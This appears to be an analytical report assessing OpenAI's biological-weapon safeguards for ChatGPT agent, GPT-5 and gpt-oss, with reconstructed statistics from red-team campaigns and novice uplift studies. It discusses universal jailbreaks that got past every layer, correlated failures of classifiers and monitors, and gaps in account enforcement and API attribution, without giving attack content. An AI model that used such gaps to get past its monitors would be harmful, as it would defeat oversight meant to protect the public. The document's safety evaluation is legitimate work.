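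The error could go in either direction. The monitor's test included jailbreaks chosen because an earlier version had missed them, so the monitor may do better on dangerous material in general. It also has more than one chance to catch such material, since it checks the user's message and the agent's tool use as well as the answer. But the classifier could do much worse than 0.960 if the user deliberately concealed the subject.

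It is even less safe to assume that the safeguards fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the nine extra techniques add nothing. Their example concerns methods for making AI systems behave as intended, but the same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's filters.

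Even if ChatGPT agent's three scores had all come from the same 1,000 prompts, the number of unsafe responses reaching users could be anywhere from zero to 121. It would be zero if the monitors caught every unsafe response, and 121 if the model and the monitors failed on exactly the same prompts.

The model and the monitor probably fail on some of the same prompts. Both work from the same taxonomy, so both may misjudge a subject that it misplaces. A request that hides its purpose from the model may also hide it from the monitor. Attackers also search for a prompt that gets past every safeguard and then reuse it, rather than choosing prompts at random.

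The 12.1% figure is not an upper limit either, because it covers only the prompts in one test set. A new universal jailbreak could make the model fail far more often. In one test in its trends report, UK AISI spent more than seven hours developing an attack on a leading system, which then succeeded on 89% of harmful biological requests. An attack on a system released six months earlier had taken ten minutes to develop and succeeded 98% of the time. The institute did not name either system, and it cautioned that a model's compliance does not show that its answers are accurate or that a novice could use them. Still, the newer system's added protection mainly increased the time needed to find an attack and did little to reduce how often the attack worked.

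Layers of safeguards can also fail together. FAR.AI reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that in its later work on GPT-5 it got past every real-time safeguard at once. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability before release.

A per-prompt rate understates the chance that someone who keeps trying will get an unsafe response. If each hard prompt had an independent 2.4% chance of getting through, a person who sent 100 of them would receive at least one unsafe response about 91% of the time. Under OpenAI's threat model, one such response would probably not be enough to cause severe harm, and the failed attempts would give OpenAI's reviewers many chances to notice the person. Whether they would stop the person depends on account enforcement, which the calculation leaves out. The AI Lab Watch post predicted that banned users would simply open more accounts.

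## ChatGPT agent: why the remaining risk was judged small enough

OpenAI accepted that someone might still get past all of ChatGPT agent's safeguards after release. The SAG had to judge whether that remaining risk was small enough. OpenAI published the group's conclusion in a single clause, writing that the internal Safeguards Report had "informed SAG's finding that these safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risks". It described the safeguards section of the system card as a public summary of that report.

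Those words give the group's conclusion but not its reasons. OpenAI gives reasons later in the card, but presents them as its own beliefs and does not attribute them to the SAG. The group may have relied on the same argument or on a different one. It had the full report, including details that OpenAI withheld from the public because they could help attackers. Someone who knew how quickly OpenAI's reviewers close accounts, for example, could reasonably be more or less confident than a reader of the public card. Flaws in the published argument are therefore not necessarily flaws in the group's judgment.

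### The argument about undiscovered jailbreaks

OpenAI acknowledged that a universal jailbreak, its main worry, might turn up after launch. It considered the risk sufficiently minimized for three main reasons:

- Finding a universal jailbreak would be difficult.
- OpenAI might ban users who tried to get dangerous biological content, and in extreme cases report them to the police.
- OpenAI expected to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks, and respond to them, through its bug bounty and its rapid remediation team.

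Testing before release gives some support to the claim that the safeguards are hard to bypass, because FAR.AI found only partial bypasses and UK AISI had inside information when it found its seven universal attacks. But seven is a lot to find in roughly two months. The card does not report attackers' success relative to the resources they spent, a more useful measure that OpenAI suggests in its framework. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) later reported more than 5,000 hours of stress-testing of its biological safeguards over three campaigns. Estimating difficulty from those hours would also require the number of jailbreaks they produced.

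A jailbreak can also be hard for any one person to find but likely to be found when many people try. If each serious attempt has a 1% chance of producing one, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

In July there was little evidence on how well bans worked, because the published test covered only red teamers who were not trying to hide. UK AISI's testers set off many moderation flags in their later work, which suggests that building a jailbreak on the live product tends to get flagged. Using a finished jailbreak may raise far fewer flags. If it works because the monitors no longer recognize the content as dangerous, they may also fail to raise the flag that would have led a reviewer to the account.

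This matters for how much comfort to take from the weeks or months that an attack would need. NTI's *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, takes the long timescale as a reason why detection is feasible with proper safeguards. That depends on how likely OpenAI is to notice an attacker in any given week:

| Chance of detection each week | Chance of lasting 8 weeks undetected | Chance of lasting 26 weeks undetected |
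|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 6% |
| 1% | 92% | 77% |

If the chance of detection were 10% a week, a six-month project would probably fail, but at 1% it would probably go unnoticed. These figures are illustrative and assume that each week is independent of the last. OpenAI did not publish a detection rate, or even a typical time between a user's first dangerous request and a ban.

OpenAI had patched all seven of UK AISI's attacks, which showed that it could fix a problem once it knew about it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation later reported two security holes in the released agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, which suggests that it could move quickly, though the holes had nothing to do with biology. OpenAI did not say how long it had taken to patch the biological jailbreaks.

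### A jailbreak that stays private

OpenAI's reasoning about patches applies to jailbreaks that people discover publicly. Someone who wanted to make a weapon would have strong reason to keep a jailbreak secret, and the bounty is unlikely to persuade them to report it. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) accepted only vetted applicants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The bounty could still lead to a fix for a jailbreak that its finder keeps private. Another researcher might find the same weakness independently, or a patch for a different attack might also block it. Both become more likely as more people search for longer. In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty an ongoing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026), which should encourage more searching.

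The rapid remediation team also looks for jailbreaks in ChatGPT's own traffic. This is the only part of the patching argument that applies directly to a secret jailbreak, and it requires the team to spot something the live monitors missed. A slower review of old conversations might reveal a pattern that no single exchange does. But OpenAI described this process and did not report testing it.

For a private jailbreak, OpenAI's case depends on how hard it is to find one and how likely OpenAI is to catch the person using it. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* identifies the assumption that users cannot persistently jailbreak the system as the weakest in the case. That seems right, although OpenAI has a partial answer. The attacker must intend mass harm, need the model's help with biology, and either have the skill to break the safeguards or get help from a friend or seller who does. Few people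 are likely to meet all of those conditions, but OpenAI's safeguard tests could not have measured how many do.

### Four smaller risks

OpenAI listed four other risks that would remain after launch and gave a reason for accepting each. Only the reason for accepting incremental leaking is a measurement.

Policy grey areas arise because experts disagree about which dual-use information is dangerous, so OpenAI's rules may allow something they should not. OpenAI accepted this risk because it had written the rules conservatively and expected the agent to refuse too much rather than too little. Some of the test results fit that expectation. Red teamers flagged 25 needless refusals, and about a third of the reasoning monitor's alarms were false. But OpenAI decided that its policy allowed an unstated number of the red teamers' 16 above-threshold submissions. In those cases, the policy conflicted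 with a rubric based on the threat model, which is the kind of conflict OpenAI had described. OpenAI may have been right to follow the policy each time, but the cases show that the grey area was real and that the agent sometimes gave answers that fell within it.

Another risk was that users might briefly see dangerous information while the agent worked, either in a summary of the model's reasoning or in the record of its actions, even if the monitors then blocked the final answer. OpenAI believed this material was unlikely to be detailed and actionable enough to cause harm. OpenAI could have checked this fairly easily by taking a sample of blocked requests, recovering everything the user saw before the block, and having biologists grade it with the rubrics they were already using.

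OpenAI also counted its planned trusted access programme as a risk, because vetted users might misuse the detailed answers they received or give someone else access. It judged the risk minimal because the programme would have strict conditions and would vet applicants' biosafety and security. OpenAI expected these measures to work but could not yet test them on participants, because it was still building the programme in July 2025 and had none.

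Incremental leaking is the risk that a user asks for a little more detail each time, or combines answers from several sessions that are harmless on their own. A filter that judges one exchange at a time has difficulty stopping this, because there may be no single exchange it should block. OpenAI considered the risk low based on an experiment in which, it wrote, novices "were unable to gain significant uplift". "Uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from a model.

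### The novice study

OpenAI ran the experiment in two waves. In the first, experienced red teamers with no background in biosafety tried out the method. In the second, a contractor supplied the novices, who had backgrounds in science and technology subjects other than biology and were to act as malicious users. All participants spent at least a day getting used to ChatGPT agent before taking two 60-minute quizzes. For one quiz they could use search engines and other resources but no language model. For the second they had a version of the agent from shortly before release, with safeguards in place.

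Each quiz had 10 to 15 questions about producing either the toxin abrin or anthrax, and each question required a long written answer. Graders gave partial credit for answers that were specific and complete. The average scores, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Topic | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

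The group sizes suggest that people switched topics between quizzes, so the 48 who took the anthrax quiz unaided later took the abrin quiz with the agent. If so, each row compares different people, and everyone took the quiz with the agent second. Practice could then have raised the scores with the agent, or tiredness could have lowered them.

OpenAI measured the agent's effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. It designed the study to detect a *d* of 0.6, which it called a large effect, though by the usual convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. It then tested whether the effect on each quiz was greater than 0.6. The p-values were 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax, far from significant, and OpenAI concluded that the agent did not have a large effect.

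The conclusion does not follow from that test. A superiority test of this kind starts from the assumption that the effect is 0.6 or less, and a significant result is a reason to reject that assumption. A non-significant result means only that the researchers have no such reason, which could be because the effect is small or because the study is too small. If there had been five people in each group, OpenAI would almost certainly have got a non-significant result too. If the agent's true effect had been exactly 0.6, the result would have been non-significant 95% of the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result on the abrin quiz, the true effect would have had to be about 1.2, twice the size that OpenAI called large.

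However, the same p-values do support OpenAI when read in the other direction. If the true effect were at least 0.6, the probability of a study like this giving results as low as OpenAI's would be at most 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for abrin and 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 for anthrax. This is good evidence against a large effect on the anthrax quiz. The evidence on the abrin quiz is borderline, and because OpenAI rounded the p-value, the exact probability could fall on either side of the conventional 0.05 threshold.

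### How large the effect may have been

A reader can recover the approximate effect sizes, which OpenAI did not report, from the confidence intervals. The ± figure in a 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors, and a standard error is the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores) divided by the square root of the number of people. Therefore:

standard deviation ≈ (± figure ÷ 1.96) × √n

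For the abrin quiz, this gives 13.5 points without the agent and 27.9 points with it. Pooling the two, with weights for the size of each group, gives:

√[(37 × 13.5² + 47 × 27.9²) ÷ 84] ≈ 22.7 points

*d* ≈ (50.5 − 44.7) ÷ 22.7 ≈ 0.26

For the anthrax quiz, the standard deviations are 26.2 and 28.4 points, which pool to 27.1:

*d* ≈ (36.9 − 37.8) ÷ 27.1 ≈ −0.03

The agent's estimated effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation on one topic and about zero on the other. P-values recalculated from these estimates are very close to the published ones, so the reconstruction is probably sound.

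The estimates are also imprecise. By the same one-sided 5% standard, the study can rule out effects above about 0.6 for abrin and about 0.34 for anthrax. An average gain of around 13 percentage points on the abrin quiz therefore remains possible. Nobody knows whether a gain of that size on a written quiz would affect a real attempt, and OpenAI did not explain why it chose 0.6 as the size that mattered.

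The abrin scores were twice as spread out with the agent as without it, which is a little worrying. Some participants may have got a lot of help while others met refusals or wasted their time. When the danger is that one person kills thousands, the best few results matter more than the average. But the anthrax scores were almost as spread out without the agent as with it, so the people who took the abrin quiz unaided may just have been an unusually uniform group. OpenAI could have settled this by publishing the individual scores, or the share of people in each group who scored above some dangerous level.

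### One hour against weeks or months

OpenAI describes the experiment cautiously, calling the exercises an imperfect proxy for real conditions and saying that they give "some additional reassurance". But in its argument about remaining risk, OpenAI treats the same experiment as a demonstration that incremental leaking is unlikely to matter, which the experiment is poorly suited to show.

Participants had an hour to give 10 to 15 long answers, or four to six minutes for each. If the model refused a question, they had little time to rephrase it and almost none to build up an answer from harmless pieces over several sessions. An attacker like the one in OpenAI's threat model would have weeks or months. OpenAI had also built its detailed map of an attack around a respiratory virus, which neither quiz covered.

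Leaving the safeguards on was right for a study of the risk that remains after safeguards, but it makes the low scores hard to interpret. The agent may have been little more useful than a search engine, the safeguards may have blocked useful answers, or the novices may not have known what to ask. The reason matters because a jailbreak could get around the safeguards, and a more patient person could learn what to ask, but neither would help much if the agent adds little to a search engine.

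The red teamers with PhDs had provided more relevant evidence about incremental leaking, because they could submit several conversations to be judged together. They were not novices and the safeguards were early versions, so their submissions above the threshold do not prove that such leaking was a serious danger at launch. But OpenAI cited only the novice study when it called the risk low.

Later research on other models suggests that the time people are given affects how much a model helps them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest computer-based tasks and recorded their best answer at regular intervals. People with access to several language models improved over time on most of the task sets, while people with only the internet hardly improved. Overall, access to the models raised accuracy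 from about 5% to 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). However, the models did not help on one long virology task.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of the participants given models showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards. This is weaker evidence of a failure than it sounds. They inferred it from what participants wrote in their responses, and most of the questions came from benchmarks and may not have been ones the safeguards were meant to block.

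Laboratory evidence better supports OpenAI's conclusion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks. Half could use leading models with the safety classifiers off. In that group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the group that had only the internet. So even eight weeks of help from models without safety classifiers may not be enough for most novices to complete such work.

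Like OpenAI's quiz, that trial had a non-significant result that left a wide range of possibilities open. So few people finished that the models' true effect could have been anywhere between cutting the success rate to a quarter and multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers calculated that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and cautioned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. They also tracked partial progress, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an earlier pilot with OpenAI's o1 model, was also too small to give significant results.

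A better test of incremental leaking would borrow from these studies. Novices would work for several weeks on harmless tasks that trigger the same safeguards as dangerous ones. They could split a request across sessions and accounts, but account bans would be switched on. Graders would score each person's accumulated notes every few days, since the danger comes from the answers combined. One group would have only the internet, a second the product as released, and a third the helpful-only model. The difference between the second and third groups' scores would show how much the safeguards held back.

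In such a study, researchers would also need to set the smallest worrying effect in advance, and then test whether the true effect was below it. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a *d* of 0.2 when the true effect is zero, they would need about 310 people in each group, several times as many as OpenAI had. Even in a smaller study, they could record the date each participant's notes first became complete enough to be dangerous and the date OpenAI closed the account.

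## GPT-5: the same safeguards, extended to developers

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. GPT-5 is a family of models behind a router, which sends most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. When users reach their usage limits, "mini" versions of the two take over. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and applied the High safeguards to it and to gpt-5-thinking-mini (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). The card does not list gpt-5-main, or a reasoning model for developers that is smaller than gpt-5-thinking-mini, among the models whose traffic OpenAI screens for biology.

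Most of GPT-5's safeguards came from ChatGPT agent. The biggest change was that OpenAI offered the model to outside developers as well as ChatGPT users, so the SAG had to consider people OpenAI might not be able to identify.

### A model much like o3, treated as High

In July, OpenAI had justified treating ChatGPT agent as High by arguing that it was slightly better than models already close to that threshold. It gave a different reason in August, writing that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of the threshold and that the company was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates".

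The July argument would not have worked well for GPT-5, because the tests showed hardly any gain. SecureBio, the nonprofit that had tested the agent, found gpt-5-thinking about as capable as o3, which OpenAI had released below High in April. It ran each model ten times on each benchmark and reported these average scores:

| Benchmark | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
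| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | No score given |

Both models did much better than the experts, even though SecureBio gave each expert questions suited to their specialty. In longer simulated tasks, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking did slightly worse than the helpful-only version of o3 on two, slightly better on one, and nearly the same on another. With its safeguards on, gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt in those tasks.

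SecureBio's scores also raise a doubt about testing with helpful-only models. On the pathogen test, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored 42.9%, almost 11 points below the normal version. The helpful-only o3 scored about 12 points below the normal o3. The normal models rarely refused these questions, so removing refusals could do little to raise their scores, and the extra training may have made the helpful-only models somewhat less capable. If so, tests on a helpful-only model could understate how much help someone would get from a jailbroken copy of the released model. The two versions of gpt-5-thinking dated from different weeks in July, which might account for some of the gap between them.

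OpenAI's own tests gave much the same results. OpenAI added a new test, TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, with three questions about mistakes in each. The procedures are not available online, so a model cannot look up the answers. gpt-5-thinking scored highest on this test, but only one percentage point above o3. ChatGPT agent still scored highest on errors in published protocols, and o3 on tacit knowledge.

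Preparing early gave OpenAI a chance to find faults in the new tools it needed to screen developers' traffic while the model was still near the threshold instead of well past it. But outsiders could now infer less about the model itself from the label "treated as High", because OpenAI had mainly justified the decision by what later versions might be able to do, even though it still called it precautionary.

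OpenAI was still running o3 in August, with early versions of the safeguards and a poorer record of refusing dangerous requests than gpt-5-thinking. If the two models were about equally capable in biology, a person whom gpt-5-thinking refused could have tried o3.

### Screening users whom OpenAI cannot see

GPT-5 was the first release that OpenAI both treated as High in biology and offered through its application programming interface (API), which lets developers' software send prompts to the model and receive the answers. When someone uses a developer's app instead of ChatGPT, they deal with the developer rather than with OpenAI, and OpenAI may see only a stream of requests from one large customer.

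To tell those people apart, OpenAI added an API field called safety_identifier, where developers can label the end user behind each request. The field was optional at first. If OpenAI sees repeated requests for harmful biological information, it recommends the field to the developer and may withdraw access to the model if the developer declines. Once the developer uses the field, OpenAI can review one end user's requests and reject all later ones from that person without cutting off the app's other users.

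OpenAI said that, depending on the case, it may also withhold answers from a flagged user until its monitor has checked them, or run the monitor while the model is writing and cut the answer off. This implies that a user who has not yet raised suspicion might receive a dangerous answer before the monitor has finished checking it, in which case OpenAI would learn of the misuse only afterward.

Some API customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which OpenAI does not keep the model's answers. OpenAI still screens those answers for biological and chemical risk and can act on what it detects. But a reviewer who becomes suspicious of such a customer cannot reread the earlier answers, which makes it harder to catch someone who is collecting information in small pieces.

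OpenAI looks for signs that developers themselves are trying to get around the safeguards, and can suspend their accounts in response. It may also ask for payment or identity details before granting full access.

The other new safeguard was "safe-completion" training, in which OpenAI rewards the model for being as helpful as possible while keeping the answer itself safe. OpenAI had trained earlier models to either help with a request or refuse it, depending on whether the request broke the rules. This works against openly malicious requests, but it suits biology poorly because a researcher and an attacker may ask the same question, and an overview may be harmless even when a detailed answer is not. After safe-completion training, the model should respond to dual-use questions by explaining the general science and leaving out the working details.

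OpenAI reported that this made the model safer, especially on dual-use prompts, and more helpful overall, and that its remaining failures were less severe. The approach suits the API because the model no longer has to infer an unknown user's intent. However, the model now sometimes gives a partial answer where an older one would have given none, so safety depends more on whether it leaves out the right details.

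### What OpenAI carried over without new tests

OpenAI screened GPT-5 with the same topical classifier and reasoning monitor it had used for ChatGPT agent. It therefore "did not conduct additional testing" of the classifier and monitor as separate systems, and reprinted their July scores.

The Preparedness Framework encourages this kind of reuse. A new model does not in itself make a detector worse, but it may produce different text for the detector to classify. The hard cases in July included answers near the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Safe-completion training encourages a model to answer as fully as the rules allow, which could produce more answers near that border. OpenAI could have checked this by running its existing test prompts through gpt-5-thinking and having biologists label the answers.

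OpenAI again relied on the novice study to call the risk of incremental leaking low, although the study's participants had used ChatGPT agent rather than gpt-5-thinking and had not used the API. OpenAI also kept a reference to the safety of "the agent system" in the passage on trusted access. The trusted-access programme, now named the Life Science Research Special Access Program, was still not ready.

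The published argument about GPT-5's remaining risk was largely the one made in July. The SAG may still have considered GPT-5 separately, as the August card describes a good deal of new red-teaming.

### How GPT-5 performed under attack

OpenAI did retest the model's training, using the same two sets of prompts as in July. The scores are the share of responses that were safe with no help from the monitors:

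| Prompts | o3 | ChatGPT agent | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts from red teamers with PhDs | 0.829 | 0.879 | 0.921 | 0.936 |
| Prompts resembling dangerous or borderline real traffic | 0.899 | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.968 |

On the red teamers' prompts, gpt-5-thinking gave an unsafe response 7.9% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the agent. On the prompts resembling real traffic, it did slightly worse, at 4.3% against the agent's 3.1%. OpenAI again did not report the number of prompts, so either difference could be partly due to chance.

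OpenAI then ran three campaigns in which people tried to get help with biological weapons. In the first, red teamers who had or were studying for PhDs compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 and judged gpt-5-thinking safer 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 53.2% to 66.9%). In the second, red teamers worked with one model at a time and tried to score as high as possible on ten rubrics. The two models' scores were similar, though o3 often revealed slightly more. Both results favour GPT-5, but a comparison with o3 cannot show that the new model was safe enough.

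The API campaign comes closer to answering that question. OpenAI hired 19 people with PhDs in biology and gave them ten days to find jailbreaks. About half had attacked OpenAI's models through the API before, and the others had backgrounds in computational biology. They spent about 380 hours searching, shared what they learned as they went, and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Most of the reports included some content that broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI judged that only three contained information specific enough to be of practical use, and said its monitor would have blocked those.

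That is one useful result for every 127 hours of expert work, or roughly three weeks for one person working full time. This suggests that a small, skilled and patient team could get past the model's training if that were the only safeguard. The monitor therefore mattered a great deal, but three cases are too few to show how reliable it was.

Gray Swan, which runs an online platform for attacking AI systems, supplied a larger sample. Its participants made 28,367 attempts against the ten rubrics and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI sorted these into six types and examined ten examples of each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two had been wrongly graded as harmful.

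So the monitor missed none of 58 genuine cases. If the cases were independent, a true miss rate above about 5% would be unlikely, because at that rate the monitor would catch all 58 only about one time in 20. But jailbreaks of the same type probably succeed or fail together. If each type is counted as one case, there are only six, and the same reasoning rules out only miss rates above about 39%. The result is encouraging for those six types, but it is much weaker evidence about how the monitor would handle other types.

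OpenAI also reported that the system blocked Gray Swan's participants after every four messages on average. This supports OpenAI's claim that people who probe the model for biological content get noticed, at least when they don't try to hide it.

FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking the API. It found several partial weaknesses, including a general technique that got past some of the layers and a possible way past the monitoring system, though using the latter made the model's answers much worse. According to OpenAI's card, FAR.AI did not find a jailbreak that defeated every layer and still produced good answers. FAR.AI later reported that it had got past all the real-time safeguards before OpenAI fixed the problem. That is less reassuring, but both accounts could be true if the answers were poor. FAR.AI also thought that the monitor and the model's refusals had improved on earlier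 systems in some respects.

Microsoft's red team tested a much wider range of harms. More than 70 of its experts took part, and its software ran almost a million hostile conversations. The team found that gpt-5-thinking resisted generic single-message attacks. Attacks tailored over several messages sometimes worked, but they took considerable effort and generally led to harms of moderate severity.

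In September, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of stress-testing for its biological safeguards. That figure may be too high. The GPT-5 card had given the same figure for all external red-teaming of the model, including work on violent attacks and on malicious instructions hidden in web pages. If these are the same hours, only some of them went to testing biological safeguards.

### A favourable finding with a jailbreak still open

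UK AISI's testers, who had inside information about the monitors as they did with ChatGPT agent, found more serious problems. Several jailbreaks overcame gpt-5-thinking's refusals without making it any less capable, although the monitor flagged the resulting content. One jailbreak got past every layer, including the monitor, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the system card on launch day.

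According to OpenAI, the SAG nevertheless found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks under our Preparedness Framework". The July finding used the same words but didn't mention the framework. The difference matters little because the framework's standard applied then too. OpenAI again published the group's conclusion without its reasons.

The finding is compatible with the open jailbreak because the framework does not require safeguards to be perfect. But OpenAI claimed the safeguards were robust in the sense that, with them in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes in its threat model. A method that defeats every automated layer undercuts that claim for as long as it works, and OpenAI's case then depends on enforcement.

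OpenAI responded that creating the jailbreak would in practice have set off numerous flags, brought the account to the attention of its enforcement staff and eventually led to a ban.

As with the agent, OpenAI's answer is more persuasive about an attacker who has to develop the jailbreak on the live product than about one who obtains it ready-made. OpenAI could have added that this jailbreak probably would not have worked for long. A weakness that OpenAI closes within days is of limited use in an attack that takes weeks or months. But OpenAI gave no date for the patch.

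OpenAI also leaves the known jailbreak out of its final argument that the remaining risk was small enough. That argument deals with "previously unknown universal jailbreaks" that people might discover after release. OpenAI had promised to outline any unaddressed FAR.AI findings there, but its list of remaining risks describes no specific vulnerability.

Forbidding every release while a jailbreak is open would probably be a mistake, because skilled testers keep finding new ones and a strict rule would give a company a reason to stop looking. But it would have been reasonable to require OpenAI to finish the patch and let UK AISI try to break it again first, which would have delayed the API slightly. The framework allows the SAG to recommend such conditions, but OpenAI did not say whether the group considered any.

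### Telling a malicious developer from a malicious user

OpenAI added a risk about the API to its July list of other remaining risks and dropped the risk that users might glimpse dangerous information while the agent worked.

The new risk is that OpenAI may not know who is responsible for a dangerous request. A developer might be trying to extract biological information, or a customer might be doing so without the developer's knowledge. Cutting off an innocent developer would punish every user of the product for one user's behaviour, but blocking a single end user would achieve little if the developer were the attacker.

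The safety_identifier field helps most when the developer is honest. OpenAI relies on the developer to assign the labels, and a dishonest one could misreport who is asking, so OpenAI also needs identity checks and signs of suspicious behaviour on the developer's account. Even with honest developers, OpenAI would have to recognize the same person across unrelated products to see everything that person had asked.

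OpenAI accepted the risk because it had a system of automated and manual checks to tell the two groups apart, which it said its red-teaming had validated. The published tests only weakly support that claim. The 19 biologists and FAR.AI attacked the model through the API, so their work helps show whether someone with direct access could get dangerous answers. OpenAI did not describe a test in which a hostile customer hid behind an innocent developer's app, or report how often its staff correctly identified who was at fault. It could easily run such a test by setting up several ordinary-looking apps, having red teamers act as users of some and developers of others, and checking whether its reviewers blocked the right people.

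### Evidence from after the release

OpenAI's bug bounty could have contributed little to the SAG's judgment on GPT-5, because bounty testing of the agent had begun only nine days before GPT-5's release. OpenAI reported no bounty results in the GPT-5 card or in its September account of testing with the two governments.

That account does show that OpenAI kept repairing the safeguards. OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week from May until GPT-5's release. Some of the institute's reports led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its rules, and others to train the classifiers further. OpenAI also tested its monitors against a set of universal jailbreaks that the institute had found by hand and with automated tools. OpenAI did not say whether the set included the jailbreak that was open in August, or when it closed that jailbreak.

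The two governments supported the account in general terms. The UK AI Security Institute welcomed OpenAI's decision to share what it had learned. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, described "concrete security improvements" from the American testers' work. Both referred readers to the companies' own posts for details, so their statements confirm the collaboration but provide no separate measure of how strong the safeguards had become.

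Journalists provided a more independent check in October. Abdullahi (2025) reported in *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* that NBC News used a jailbreak on four OpenAI models: o4-mini, GPT-5-mini and two models whose weights anyone can download. The journalists found that the models consistently agreed to help with extremely dangerous requests about explosives and chemical weapons as well as biological agents.

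The main GPT-5 model did better, refusing in all 20 of NBC's tests, according to the text of the broadcaster's report in the AI Incident Database. That is a good result against one method, but 20 refusals in a row would not be surprising even if the method worked up to about 14% of the time. NBC also noted that ChatGPT sends some queries to GPT-5-mini, so a person who chose GPT-5 would not always get the model that refused.

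The result for GPT-5-mini is awkward for OpenAI because gpt-5-thinking-mini, which appears to be the same model, scored better of the two on both of OpenAI's fixed sets of prompts. High scores on known prompts evidently did not protect it against a new jailbreak. The monitors were also supposed to screen all of its traffic, but the topical classifier looks for biology, so it might have let requests about explosives through while working as designed. NBC's tests did not show that a novice could have used the answers, or how OpenAI would have treated an account that kept asking for them.

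In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that in the summer of 2025 hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes the Journal's findings. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and, according to people familiar with the matter, judged some of them "deadly accurate". Some of the instructions were simple enough for a high-school student to follow. OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons and that it refers credible threats to law enforcement.

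These reports come from unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many of the exchanges involved gpt-5-thinking or happened after its release. Most poisonings would also fall far short of the framework's definition of severe harm. With those caveats, the episode somewhat supports the enforcement part of OpenAI's case, since the company found the users and closed their accounts. It counts against robustness, because the users had already received the answers. The number of users OpenAI missed is unknown.

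According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Journal reported in the same investigation that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, but that OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives had also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

OpenAI's public card still describes gpt-5-thinking as a model that OpenAI treats as High, and it records no change to a lower rating. The company added a section to the card in April 2026, but on another subject. A lower rating would not necessarily have meant weaker protection, since OpenAI had kept some safeguards on o3 without treating it as High. It might also have been consistent with the test results, which had never placed gpt-5-thinking clearly above the threshold. But it would be hard to reconcile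 with OpenAI's stated aim of staying ready for more capable updates.

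## gpt-oss: open-weight models judged below High

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released two smaller reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with open weights, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own hardware. The larger model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller needs 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that after such a release it can neither add safeguards nor withdraw anyone's access.

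Most of the safeguards OpenAI relied on for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 don't carry over to gpt-oss, because the classifier, reasoning monitor and account bans all work on OpenAI's own servers. A company that hosts gpt-oss for customers can build equivalents, but a person who runs the model privately has no reason to. OpenAI trained the models to refuse dangerous requests, but people have often trained refusals out of open models. If the SAG had judged gpt-oss High, it is hard to see what safeguards could have met the framework's standard. The release therefore depended on showing that the model was not capable enough to need them.

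### Training the model as an attacker would

OpenAI normally tests a helpful-only version of a model that runs on its own servers. Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further on material of their choice. Under the framework, OpenAI therefore also tests fine-tuned versions if it plans to release the weights.

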